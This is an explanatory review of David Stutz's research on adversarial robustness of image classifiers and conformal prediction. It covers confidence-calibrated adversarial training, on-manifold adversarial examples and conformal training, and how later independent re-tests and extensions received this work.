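# Influence and reception of David Stutz's work on robustness and conformal prediction

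## The three papers and the ideas they rest on

David Stutz is a machine-learning researcher who works on the robustness of neural networks and the reliability of their confidence estimates. He earned his doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, Germany, then joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Three of his papers, published at conferences between 2019 and 2022, concern classifiers, which assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed list of labels. Two deal with deliberate attacks on classifiers, and the third with a statistical method for returning several labels at once with a guarantee.

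Stutz first worked on reconstructing the full 3D shape of cars from sparse laser scans, according to his doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2022). He then turned to robustness under his supervisors Bernt Schiele and Matthias Hein, and also studied what happens to a network when faulty or sabotaged memory flips bits in its stored weights. An internship at DeepMind led to a full-time job there, and the notes to a podcast interview, *P1 Adversarial robustness in Neural Networks, Quantization and working at DeepMind* (2023), list him as a research scientist at the company. He kept publishing with his old group, and the list on the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *David Stutz (PhD Student)* page runs to 2024.

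Stutz wrote the earliest of the three papers, *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), with Hein and Schiele, and it was presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2019. They argue that resistance to attack and ordinary accuracy need not conflict, because the usual attacked images lie off the surface on which natural images lie. The same three authors followed with *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), or CCAT, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020. They claim that a classifier can learn to give attacked inputs low confidence, so that a confidence threshold screens them out, even for kinds of attack absent from training. *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* (2021) came out of the internship, with Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Ali Taylan Cemgil and Arnaud Doucet as co-authors; ML Anthology, an index of conference papers,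 places it at ICLR 2022. The four introduce conformal training, or ConfTr, which trains a classifier together with the procedure that will later turn its scores into sets of labels. They claim that this gives smaller sets and keeps the guarantee intact.

### Attacks and defences

A classifier is a function f with adjustable weights w. It takes an input x, which for an image is a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each label. An adversarial example is an input x + δ, where an attacker has chosen the small change δ to make the classifier get it wrong. For images, x and x + δ usually look the same to a person.

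The threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make, and it defines what counts as "small". Most papers allow every change δ up to a size ε, measured by a chosen norm. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 is the number of values changed.

These norms permit very different attacks, so a classifier that withstands every attack within one threat model can still be vulnerable to attacks within another. In his tests on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Stutz used limits of 0.03 for L∞, 2 for L2, 24 for L1 and 10 for L0. Each photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. If an attacker shifts every value by 0.03, the L∞ size is 0.03 and the L2 size is about 1.66, both within the limits, but the L1 size is about 92 and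 the L0 size is 3,072, both over the limits. If the attacker instead changes ten values by the full range of 1, the L0 and L1 sizes are both 10, within the limits, but the L∞ size is 1 and the L2 size is about 3.16, both over the limits.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples generated against it as it goes along. As a formula it is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

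$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;w),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here y is the true label and L is the loss, which grows as the classifier does worse. The inner maximisation represents the attack, a search for the allowed change to each training image that raises the loss most. In practice, this search uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and moves the result back within the ε limit if it falls outside. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the images that the search found.

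Adversarial training makes a network more robust but less accurate. On CIFAR10, Stutz reports a test error of 8.3% for a normally trained network and 19.4% for one trained entirely on adversarial examples. The second network has a lower robust error, which is the share of test inputs on which some allowed change causes an error. (All the robust errors given here leave out answers that fell below a confidence threshold.) Against L∞ changes of up to 0.03, the limit used in its training, its robust error was 59.9%, compared with 100% for the normal network. Its robust error rose to 90.3% at twice that limit and to 98.3% against L2 attacks. These results are several years old, but they show the two problems with adversarial training that Stutz's papers take up, which are that it reduces accuracy and that it gives little protection against attacks outside the threat model used in training.

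A measured robust error is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. An attack may miss a successful change that exists, so a weak attack makes a weak defence look strong. Researchers therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence being tested.

This matters a great deal for classifiers with a reject option, which can decline to answer. The usual version treats the highest label probability as the classifier's confidence and rejects any input whose confidence is below a threshold. Only errors on accepted inputs then count towards the robust error. An attack that only flips the label is a poor test of such a system, because the wrong answer may have low confidence and be rejected. An adaptive attack looks for a wrong answer with high confidence. The threshold also has to be specified, since a classifier that rejects everything has a robust error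 of zero and is useless. Stutz's main results use a threshold that accepts 99% of the clean inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

The remaining idea on the robustness side is the data manifold, a low-dimensional surface on which natural inputs are assumed to lie within the much larger space of possible inputs. Choosing 3,072 pixel values at random, for example, produces static and practically never a photograph of a cat. Moving along the surface is assumed to change an image in meaningful ways, such as altering the slant or thickness of a handwritten digit. An on-manifold adversarial example stays on the surface, so it still looks like natural data, but the classifier gets it wrong. An off-manifold example has left the surface, typically through a faint pattern that no camera or pen would produce. Nobody has an exact description of this surface for real photographs, so searching along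 it requires first approximating it, usually with a generative model, a network that learns to produce new images resembling its training data.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Robust error is an empirical measurement and doesn't guarantee how the classifier will do on the next input. Conformal prediction gives a limited guarantee by turning a classifier's scores into a set of labels that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses. Paoletti (2025), in *Conformal prediction for reliable AI*, motivates the idea with a network that classifies MRI scans as normal or cancer. Besides the most likely label, a doctor needs to know which alternatives are safe to rule out.

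The common version, split conformal prediction, starts with a trained classifier and n labelled calibration examples that were not used to train it. The classifier gives each example's true label a score, which in the simplest variant is the predicted probability. The user chooses an acceptable miss rate α, sorts the n scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one in position α(n + 1), rounded down, as the threshold. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at least the threshold.

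Suppose the miss rate is 20% and the true labels of nine calibration examples received scores of 0.15, 0.30, 0.42, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70, 0.83, 0.90 and 0.97. The position is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.30. If the classifier gives a new photograph 0.48 for cat, 0.37 for dog, 0.10 for fox and 0.05 for truck, the prediction set is {cat, dog}. If another photograph gets 0.93 for truck, its set is {truck}. If a third gets 0.28, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20, no label reaches the threshold and the set is empty, which is odd but allowed in this variant.

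The 80% follows from ranking the new input's true-label score with the nine calibration scores. If all ten examples came from the same source, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions. The set misses the true label only when the new score is one of the lowest two, which happens with probability two in ten. This holds however good the classifier is, so a bad classifier gets the same coverage (the probability that the set contains the true label) but larger sets. Researchers in this field therefore compete on set size, which the ConfTr paper calls inefficiency. The number of calibration examples also matters. With nine of them and a miss rate of 5%, the cutoff's position rounds down to zero, and the set must always include every label to guarantee 95% coverage.

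The guarantee holds only on average, both over inputs and over possible calibration sets, and later work returns to these two limits repeatedly. If cats and trucks are equally common, a procedure that covers 99% of trucks and 61% of cats has 80% coverage overall and so meets an 80% guarantee. Stutz describes such unevenness as a common issue, with harder classes getting lower coverage.

The conformal guarantee also requires exchangeable data, meaning that the calibration examples and the new input could swap places without changing the probabilities. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this requirement. Scans from a new hospital with a different machine may not. Attacked inputs do not, because an attacker chooses them to affect the classifier differently from the calibration data, so the guarantee does not replace the work on robustness. Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues note that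 adversarial attacks violate the guarantee and often cause a significant loss of coverage.

The procedure above applies conformal prediction only after the classifier is trained, so the training does not optimize for small sets. ConfTr simulates the conformal step during training so that it does, and the usual calibration afterwards restores the guarantee.

### Ways of using a paper

Later authors have used these three papers in at least four ways, and the differences matter for judging influence. The weakest is citation as background, where a paper appears in a list of related work and the argument would stand without it. Use as a baseline takes more work, because someone has to run the method, or at least copy its published numbers, to compare a new method with it. But researchers often include a baseline expecting to beat it, and results from a poorly tuned one are weak evidence about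 the original. In an extension, later authors change or generalise the method itself. In independent re-testing, outsiders attack the method or rerun it to see whether the original results hold up, which provides the most evidence when the method is a defence against attacks.

A citation count adds all of these together, so a paper that breaks a defence counts as much as one that builds on it. Counts also depend on how an index handles versions. CCAT first circulated in 2019 as *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection*. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics lists that preprint separately from the 2020 conference paper, and an index that does the same will split CCAT's citations.

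Public code makes the more demanding uses much easier. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) released a PyTorch repository for CCAT that reproduces the paper's experiments and provides the training procedures and attacks as separate components. An appendix to *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* includes code for ConfTr in Python and JAX, a library for numerical computing.

### Stutz's own assessment

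Stutz discusses this work most fully in the 2022 thesis, whose closing chapter covers what remained unsolved. He writes that since the manifold paper, generative models had improved a great deal and interest in similar training methods had grown, with one group applying the idea to realistic changes in images of faces. He still considers the difficulty of approximating the true manifold the main obstacle to using such methods at larger scale. He also concedes that adversarially trained models remained less accurate than the best ordinary ones, even with deeper networks and extra data, and suggests that the field may need to rethink what it means by robustness.

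His later research dealt with a weakness in the conformal guarantee. Google Research's page for Abhijit Guha Roy lists a 2023 paper by Stutz, Cemgil, Doucet and others on conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth, where the calibration labels are open to dispute. An obvious example is when experts disagree about a medical image.

Other researchers attacked CCAT with new methods. Their most intensive attack, with 100 restarts of 1,000 steps each, raised its robust error on CIFAR10 to 92.5%, compared with 68.4% in Stutz's own evaluation. He accepts that this suggests a much less robust classifier. But he argues that the attack needed a lot of computation, taking up to 2,077 minutes, and that making attacks computationally demanding may be enough for many practical purposes. He would like future threat models to limit the attacker's computation as well as the size of the change to the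 input.

This argument has some merit, since real attackers have limited budgets. But the running times he cites are for evaluations over many test images, and an attacker may need only one image to succeed. Computing also gets cheaper, so a defence that relies on attacks being expensive weakens over time even if nobody improves the attack.

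## Confidence-calibrated adversarial training and later work on rejecting attacked inputs

Adversarial training teaches a network to be confident in the right label for every allowed change to an image. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT) attributes the method's poor protection outside its threat model to this requirement. High confidence in one label can't sensibly extend in all directions, because some lead to images of other classes, but a uniform distribution, which gives every label the same probability, can. CCAT therefore trains the network to lose confidence as an image moves in an adversarial direction, in the hope that confidence stays low beyond the training limit and under other norms.

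### How the training works

Each training step takes a batch of labelled images and leaves half of them alone. For each image in the other half, the algorithm searches for the change that gives the highest probability to any wrong label:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_{k\ne y}\; f_k(x+\delta)$$

Here f_k is the probability of label k. Ordinary adversarial training instead searches for the change that most lowers the probability of the true label, and that change may not produce a confident error.

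The network then learns to answer the changed image with a blend of the true label and the uniform distribution:

$$\tilde y=\lambda\,\text{onehot}(y)+(1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda=\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

K is the number of labels, and onehot(y) puts all the probability on the true one. The parameter ρ sets how fast the blend becomes uniform, and is 10 in the experiments. A change of 0.1ε gives λ = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so with ten labels the target for the true label is 0.35 + 0.65/10 ≈ 0.41. At the full ε, every label has a target of 0.1.

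On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the confidence threshold that accepts 99% of correctly labelled clean images was about 0.6. The training target for the true label falls below 0.6 at a change of about 0.06ε, or roughly 0.0017, which is less than half the step between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary 256-level image file. A network that matched this target exactly would reject an image almost as soon as an adversarial change began, but trained networks match it only approximately.

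The paper also proves that CCAT can classify every input correctly in a simple case where adversarial training cannot. The case has only two possible inputs, exactly ε apart, with different labels. Adversarial training trains the model on both labels at both points, so the model gets the rarer input wrong. CCAT's target at distance ε gives both labels equal probability, so the clean examples determine the prediction and the error is zero. Confidence can still be low, however. If the rarer input makes up a tenth of the data, its label gets a probability of only 0.55, which a threshold of 0.6 would reject.

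### The 2020 results

Stutz and his co-authors trained CCAT only against L∞ changes, then tested it with seven attacks for each norm, using up to 50 random restarts and 5,000 steps. Some attacks had access to the network's gradients and others only to its outputs. For each test image, they kept the most confident adversarial example from any attack or restart, which is much stricter than averaging over attacks. The table gives the errors in per cent, next to those of a network given ordinary adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images.

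| Test | SVHN, CCAT | SVHN, adversarial training | CIFAR10, CCAT | CIFAR10, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 2.1 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| L∞ up to 0.03 (used in training) | 39.1 | 56.0 | 68.4 | 62.7 |
| L∞ up to 0.06 | 53.1 | 88.4 | 92.4 | 93.7 |
| L2 up to 2 | 29.0 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 98.4 |
| L1 up to 24 | 31.7 | 99.5 | 58.8 | 98.4 |
| L0 up to 10 | 3.5 | 73.6 | 23.0 | 74.4 |

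CCAT's largest gains are against L2, L1 and L0 changes, which were not used in its training. On CIFAR10 it did slightly worse than adversarial training against the L∞ attack used to train both, and it gave almost no protection against L∞ changes twice as large. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had error rates of 43.5% and 81.0% on those two tests, using a network about ten times as large. CCAT still did better on L2 changes, with an error rate of 52.2% compared with 70.9% for TRADES. CCAT also rejected every "distal" example, which is random noise that an attacker has adjusted until the network classifies it with high confidence. The adversarially trained network accepted 75% of these on CIFAR10.

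On SVHN, the most successful single run of any attack produced an error of 23.6% against CCAT, while all the runs together reached 39.1%. Against adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. The paper takes the larger gap for CCAT to mean that CCAT is harder to attack, but it could equally mean that the attacks had not yet found all of CCAT's errors.

The L2 figures support the second reading. On these images, every L∞ change of up to 0.03 also falls within the L2 limit of 2. The true L2 error can therefore be lower than the L∞ error only because rejected inputs drop out of the average, which allows a gap of about one point on SVHN and three on CIFAR10. The measured L2 errors are lower by 10 points on SVHN and 16 on CIFAR10, so the L2 attacks must have missed errors that the L∞ attacks found. The true L2 errors were at least about 38% on SVHN and 65% on CIFAR10. CCAT may still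 have had an advantage over adversarial training here, but it was smaller than the table shows.

### Re-tests with stronger attacks

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, retrained CCAT with its original settings and tested it against two attacks that look for confident wrong answers. One was the main attack from the CCAT paper, and the other searches more thoroughly. They measured robustness with detection, which is the share of test images that the classifier accepts and labels correctly when clean, and for which no allowed change makes it accept the image with a wrong label. The last column below is 100 minus the worst-case error from 2020.

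| Data and L∞ limit | Original attack, re-run (%) | Stronger attack (%) | Implied by the 2020 worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1 | 45.3 | 60.9 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3 | 9.1 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | 43.7 | 27.7 | 31.6 |
| CIFAR10, 16/255 | 38.2 | 8.8 | 7.6 |

Most of the drop from 38.2% to 8.8% on CIFAR10 comes from re-running only one of the seven original attacks. CCAT had already failed at this perturbation size in the full 2020 evaluation. The new results differ from the original ones mainly on SVHN, where robustness to larger perturbations almost disappears.

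The last column isn't exactly comparable to the others. Chen and colleagues count rejected clean images as failures, their limits are slightly larger (8/255 is about 0.031), and their threshold rejects 5% of correctly labelled clean images instead of 1%. The higher threshold lowers the result on clean images by a few points but should help CCAT against attacks. I doubt these differences explain the fall from 46.9% to 9.1%. Adding a standard set of attacks lowered the figure further, to 5.5%.

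The comparison with adversarial training also changes. When adversarial training was given its own confidence threshold, it scored 46.1% and 11.8% on SVHN at the two limits, and 50.0% and 10.5% on CIFAR10. CCAT was far behind on CIFAR10 at the smaller limit and slightly behind in the other three cases. It stayed ahead only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where it scored 75.5% against changes of up to 0.4 and adversarial training scored 0%.

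*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had already reported signs of the same weakness. It measured accuracy at a threshold that rejects at most 5% of correctly labelled inputs. Under an attack that tries each wrong label in turn, CCAT's accuracy on CIFAR10 was 34.2%, while adversarially trained networks with other rejection rules stayed at about 55%. The attack that Stutz discusses in his thesis produced a robust error of 92.5%, doing more damage than either group's attack.

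Chen and colleagues used only L∞ attacks, so they didn't directly test CCAT's most striking claim, its robustness to other norms. But an L∞ change of 8/255 has an L2 size of at most 1.74, so their results imply that their CCAT networks' robustness to L2 changes of size 2 is at most 45.3% on SVHN and 27.7% on CIFAR10. The errors reported for CCAT in 2020 imply robustness of 71.0% and 47.8%.

Pang and colleagues ran an L2 attack at a quarter of the original limit. CCAT reached 67.1%, against 69.1% for adversarial training with the same kind of confidence rule. The attack was designed only to change the label, which should have favoured CCAT because it could reject errors made with low confidence. But adversarial training also handles changes this small, so the test provides little evidence about larger ones. Neither group tested L1 or L0 changes.

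CCAT did better on non-adversarial image corruption. Pang and colleagues tested ten kinds on CIFAR10, and CCAT beat every other training method on all of them, for example by 76.3% to 63.6% on simulated fog. Part of the lead comes from its higher accuracy on clean images. Pang and colleagues don't report rejection rates for the corrupted images, so CCAT may have rejected many of them.

### The cost of rejecting

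Chen and colleagues also argue that earlier work treats rejecting an attacked input as harmless, when it often causes problems. For example, if a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may need to step in. This criticism would apply to CCAT even if no attack ever got past it. For 99.3% of MNIST test images, they found a change of at most 0.02 that made CCAT reject the image.

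CCAT trains the network towards nearly this behaviour. The training limit ε on MNIST was 0.3, so a change of 0.02 is about 0.07ε, and the target confidence for the true label is about 0.55. If the MNIST threshold is close to the 0.6 found on SVHN, a network that had learned its target perfectly would reject an input changed by this much. Retraining more carefully would not fix this. A smaller ρ would make confidence fall more slowly, but it would also leave less of the training range with near-uniform targets, which CCAT relies on to generalise.

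Chen and colleagues define a total robust loss that penalizes rejections as well as errors. For each test image, the attacker picks the most damaging allowed change. An accepted error adds a loss of 1, and a rejection adds a loss between 0 and 1 that never increases with the size of the change. In the simplest version, the rejection loss is 1 for changes up to some fraction of ε and 0 for larger ones. Another version uses (1 − r/ε)^t for a change of size r, so the rejection loss falls gradually. The total robust loss is the average over all images and ranges from 0 to 1.

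When only rejections of clean images are penalized, CCAT scores 0.168 on MNIST, 0.547 on SVHN and 0.723 on CIFAR10 at the smaller attack limits, where lower is better. When rejecting changes of up to 5% of ε carries the same penalty as an error, its scores rise to 0.926, 1.000 and 1.000. Adversarial training with a confidence threshold scores 0.085, 0.539 and 0.501 under the same rule, almost the same as without the added penalty. CCAT's scores are similarly high under the gradual version of the penalty, at 0.945, 0.977 and 0.984 for t = 2.

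How much this matters depends on what happens after a rejection. If a bank's cheque reader passes rejected cheques to a clerk, an attacker who can force rejections wastes the clerk's time but doesn't get a false amount paid. CCAT's behaviour could be acceptable there, as long as attacks are rare, but it would be a serious fault in a self-driving car in traffic.

Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, saw the same over-rejection when they compared CCAT with a system that tries to correct errors. Their MNIST system has 16 networks, each of which predicts whether the image shows a digit from a particular group. The 16 outputs form a bit string, which the system compares with a codeword for each digit. Any two codewords differ in at least eight bits, so the system can correct up to three wrong outputs. It rejects the image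 if no codeword is within three bits of the string.

They made adversarial examples for a separate network, then gave them to both systems. With L∞ changes of up to 0.05, CCAT would have labelled 91.2% of the images correctly without a threshold, but it rejected every image at all reported thresholds from 0.3 up. The code-based system labelled 97.6% correctly and 1.6% wrongly. CCAT did better with changes of up to 0.3, because it again rejected everything while the code-based system labelled at least 43.5% wrongly. These attacks were not designed to cause confident errors, so CCAT's lack of errors against them is weak evidence of robustness. The evidence that CCAT rejects images needlessly is stronger, because even these simple attacks made it do so.

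### Whether rejection is easier than classification

Reject options are appealing because detecting an attack seems easier than classifying the attacked input correctly. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a limit on how much easier it can be. Suppose a classifier with a reject option is robust to changes of size ε, meaning that it labels the clean input correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every changed version. Then one can build an ordinary classifier, with no reject option, that is just as robust to changes of size ε/2. However, this second classifier may be too slow to use in practice.

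The construction runs the original classifier on an input that an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2, and uses its label if it gives one. If the classifier rejects the input, the construction searches everything within ε/2 for a point that the classifier accepts, and uses that point's label. The search always finds one, because the clean input is within range and the classifier accepts it. Any point it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean input, and the classifier never mislabels a point it accepts within that distance, so the label is correct. The argument has the same form as a standard result about error-correcting codes, that a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

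The search takes far too much computation to be practical for images with thousands of pixel values. Tramèr argues that the result still matters because nobody knows how to turn extra computation at test time into much more robustness, and data seems to be the scarcer resource. A detector therefore deserves suspicion if its results imply a slow classifier with record robustness. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied robustness well beyond that of the best classifiers of the time. For one, by Lee and colleagues, the results implied at least 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR10 against L∞ changes of up to 20/255. The CCAT paper had already reported a robust error of 94.1% for that detector at the much smaller limit of 0.03, using attacks aimed at the classifier and not at the detector's own score.

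CCAT is not among the 14, but the same check can be applied to it. Its L2 error of 52.2% on CIFAR10 means a robust accuracy of 47.8%, or about 43% if rejected clean images count as failures, as they do in Tramèr's analysis. By the theorem, this implies a slow classifier with 43% to 48% robust accuracy against L2 changes of size 1. The best classifiers in Tramèr's table reached 66% at size 0.85 and 36% at 1.35, and interpolating linearly gives about 57% at size 1. CCAT's reported result was therefore plausible by this standard, but the comparison between the L2 and L∞ errors above shows that it was too optimistic.

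Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting every input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. Chen and colleagues built a practical defence on this principle, which runs a short search around each input to an adversarially trained network and rejects the input if the label changes. On CIFAR10, their best version kept 57.1% robustness with detection at the smaller limit and 21.9% at the larger one, at least about twice CCAT's results. The defence is considerably slower than checking a confidence score because each prediction needs ten extra search steps.

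### Extensions of CCAT

Pang and colleagues also tried to improve CCAT directly. They object that CCAT's training controls the probability of the true label, but its reject option uses the confidence, which is the highest probability of any label. The two are equal when the classifier is right and can differ greatly when it is wrong. Rejection would be easy if the true label's probability were available, because among inputs with a confidence above one half, that probability is above one half for every correct answer and below it for every wrong one.

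Because the true label is unknown at test time, a small additional network learns to output a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying the confidence by that number gives a "rectified" confidence that should approximate the probability of the true label. Adding this network to CCAT raised accuracy on CIFAR10 from 92.4% to 94.1% on clean images and from 34.2% to 36.5% under the attack that tries each wrong label in turn. These gains are small, and CCAT remains far behind adversarial training under this attack.

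Another response to the cycle of defences and stronger attacks is to prove robustness. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common label. It also gives a radius within which, with high probability, no L2 change to the input can alter that label. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, add "uncertain" as a possible answer. They compute one radius within which the prediction keeps its label and stays confident, and a second, at least as large, within which it either stays the same or becomes uncertain. They set the threshold for "uncertain" as CCAT does, allowing a loss of at most 1% of accuracy on clean validation images.

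They also put the original CCAT network inside a smoothed classifier. On CIFAR10, at an L2 radius of 0.8, they could guarantee either the right label or an uncertain answer for 24.4% of test images, but a confident right label for only 14.0%. For a smoothed classifier built on adversarial training, the figures were 38.2% and 37.9%. The wide gap for CCAT fits its tendency to lose confidence quickly, but even with uncertain answers allowed, the CCAT version was less robust than the adversarially trained one at every radius they reported.

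## On-manifold adversarial examples and the dispute over robustness and accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on clean images, and in 2018 two groups argued that robustness and accuracy conflict. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a dataset on which no classifier can be both robust and accurate. Dong Su and colleagues compared 18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found a trade-off between the two. Stutz, Hein and Schiele replied with their 2019 paper on the data manifold.

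Each input in Tsipras's dataset has one fairly reliable feature and many weak ones. For example, the reliable feature might be +1 or −1 and match the label 90% of the time, while 400 weak features each follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0.2 for one label and −0.2 for the other. The average of the weak features identifies the label almost perfectly, because its standard deviation is only 0.05. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.4 can make the weak features look like those of the other class. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature withstands this attack but is wrong 10% of the time.

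Stutz and his co-authors object that the attacked inputs are not adversarial examples. By their definition, the original label must still be the most probable after the change. In Tsipras's dataset, the shifted input is far more likely to belong to the other class, so a classifier is right to change its answer.

This answers the constructed example but is less convincing for photographs. If photographs contain real statistical cues that people cannot see, an attacker could shift those cues until the other label became more probable, without people noticing. The definition would then exclude some of the attacks that people worry about most. It also applies only to inputs with some probability of occurring naturally, which leaves out anything off the manifold. The authors leave a more general definition to future work.

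They object that Su's comparison mixes different architectures and training methods. They ask the narrower question of whether a given model becomes less robust as it becomes more accurate.

### Searching along the manifold

An ordinary attack changes pixels directly. The on-manifold attack instead uses an encoder, which compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z called a latent code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. The attacker looks for a small change ζ to the code that raises the classifier's loss:

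$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta);w),\,y\big)$$

The decoder generates every image the search considers, so these images stay on the manifold as far as the decoder represents the manifold correctly. On-manifold adversarial training replaces the search over pixels in the usual training loop with this search.

Stutz and his co-authors built a dataset called Fonts to have one case where the manifold is known. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each with 112 random combinations of shifting, shearing, scaling and rotation, making 1.12 million images of 28 × 28 pixels. The program that draws the letters serves as a perfect decoder. For EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CelebA (faces of celebrities), they had to learn a decoder, and they trained a separate generative model for each class so that changing the code would be unlikely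 to change the true label.

### The four claims

The paper's first claim is that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. On Fonts, the authors searched for the closest image the decoder could produce and measured the distance to it. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they approximated the manifold near each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. On all three datasets, ordinary adversarial examples were clearly further from the manifold than test images or on-manifold examples.

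They also give a theoretical reason. If a trained classifier's loss is low and nearly constant on the manifold near an image, moving along the manifold cannot raise it much. The direction of steepest increase, which gradient-based attacks follow, must then be at right angles to the manifold.

Random noise would also produce most of the measured distance, which weakens this evidence. The images have 784 dimensions, so a random change would have only about 6% of its squared length inside a 50-dimensional space. The theoretical argument also fails wherever the loss varies along the manifold, as it must near any on-manifold adversarial example.

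The second claim is that on-manifold adversarial examples exist, and the attack found them on all four datasets. On Fonts and EMNIST they look like plausible characters, but on CelebA many are unrealistic because the learned decoder is poor.

The third claim is that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors. They could have occurred as natural data, so a classifier that gets them wrong is making an ordinary mistake. As the authors added training images, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. On-manifold training also reduced test error on Fonts, especially with few training images, and the benefit remained with a learned decoder. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. Replacing the learned decoder with a search over shifts, rotations and similar transformations restored the gain on both datasets.

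To test the fourth claim, that robustness and generalization need not conflict, the authors again varied the number of training images. Ordinary attacks succeeded about equally often regardless of the network's accuracy, except after adversarial training, when robustness and test error were clearly related. The first version of the paper concluded that "regular robustness is independent of generalization". The published abstract says only that the two are "not necessarily contradicting goals", though a section heading still uses the stronger wording.

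The evidence better supports the weaker wording. Attacks on some of the networks succeeded nearly 100% of the time at every level of accuracy, so these networks had almost no robustness to lose and could not have shown a conflict. The experiment also varies the amount of data, whereas the practical dispute is about the accuracy lost by switching to adversarial training. The result on Fonts is more relevant to that dispute. An adversarially trained network matched the accuracy of a normal one when it had 1.5 to 2 times as much data, so at least on that dataset, extra data could make up for the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

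### Dependence on the decoder and the labels

On-manifold training needs a decoder that keeps the true label fixed. Stutz and his co-authors tested training without this guarantee by using one generative model for all classes. Even when they lowered the limit η to 0.1, some decoded images changed class. Training on these images under their old labels gave slightly lower accuracy than normal training on both Fonts and EMNIST. The method therefore requires approximate class boundaries in advance, which are what the classifier is supposed to learn. Separate models for each class get this information from the training labels, and any errors in them carry over to the classifier.

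The search for harmful changes also mattered, since random changes to the latent code did not help on Fonts or EMNIST. But in *Staying on the Manifold*, Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) found that random noise that follows the manifold improved generalization when the manifold was highly curved, and did at least as well as training without noise on simpler manifolds. Whether an adversarial search is worth its extra computation may depend on the shape of the data.

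### Tests on larger datasets

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the original experiments. The closest is *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* by Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022). They trained classifiers on ordinary adversarial examples, on-manifold ones or both, using generative models conditioned on each image's class. The table shows accuracy in per cent on clean images, under a pixel attack and under an attack on the latent code.

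| Training | CIFAR10, clean | CIFAR10, pixel attack | CIFAR10, latent attack | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, pixel attack | ImageNet, latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial, pixels | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| Adversarial, latent codes | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 | 78.1 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Both | 79.2 | 49.8 | 28.5 | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

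On CIFAR10, on-manifold training lowered clean accuracy by almost 13 points, more than ordinary adversarial training did. This contradicts the third claim as a general rule. The 2019 paper had reported that the benefit shrinks with a poor decoder, but a loss this large goes well beyond a reduced benefit. On MNIST, clean accuracy hardly changed.

The ImageNet results are much more favourable. On-manifold training raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points, and training on both kinds of example kept nearly all of that gain and nearly all the robustness of ordinary adversarial training. The resulting classifier was more accurate and far more robust than a normal one, which should be possible according to the fourth claim.

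However, Xiao and colleagues took their ImageNet settings from a 2020 study by Lin and colleagues, who projected a subset of ImageNet images onto the manifold of a generative model. If Xiao and colleagues used the same images, the manifold was known exactly, as on Fonts. The improvement would then be weak evidence about ordinary photographs, for which the CIFAR10 result is more informative.

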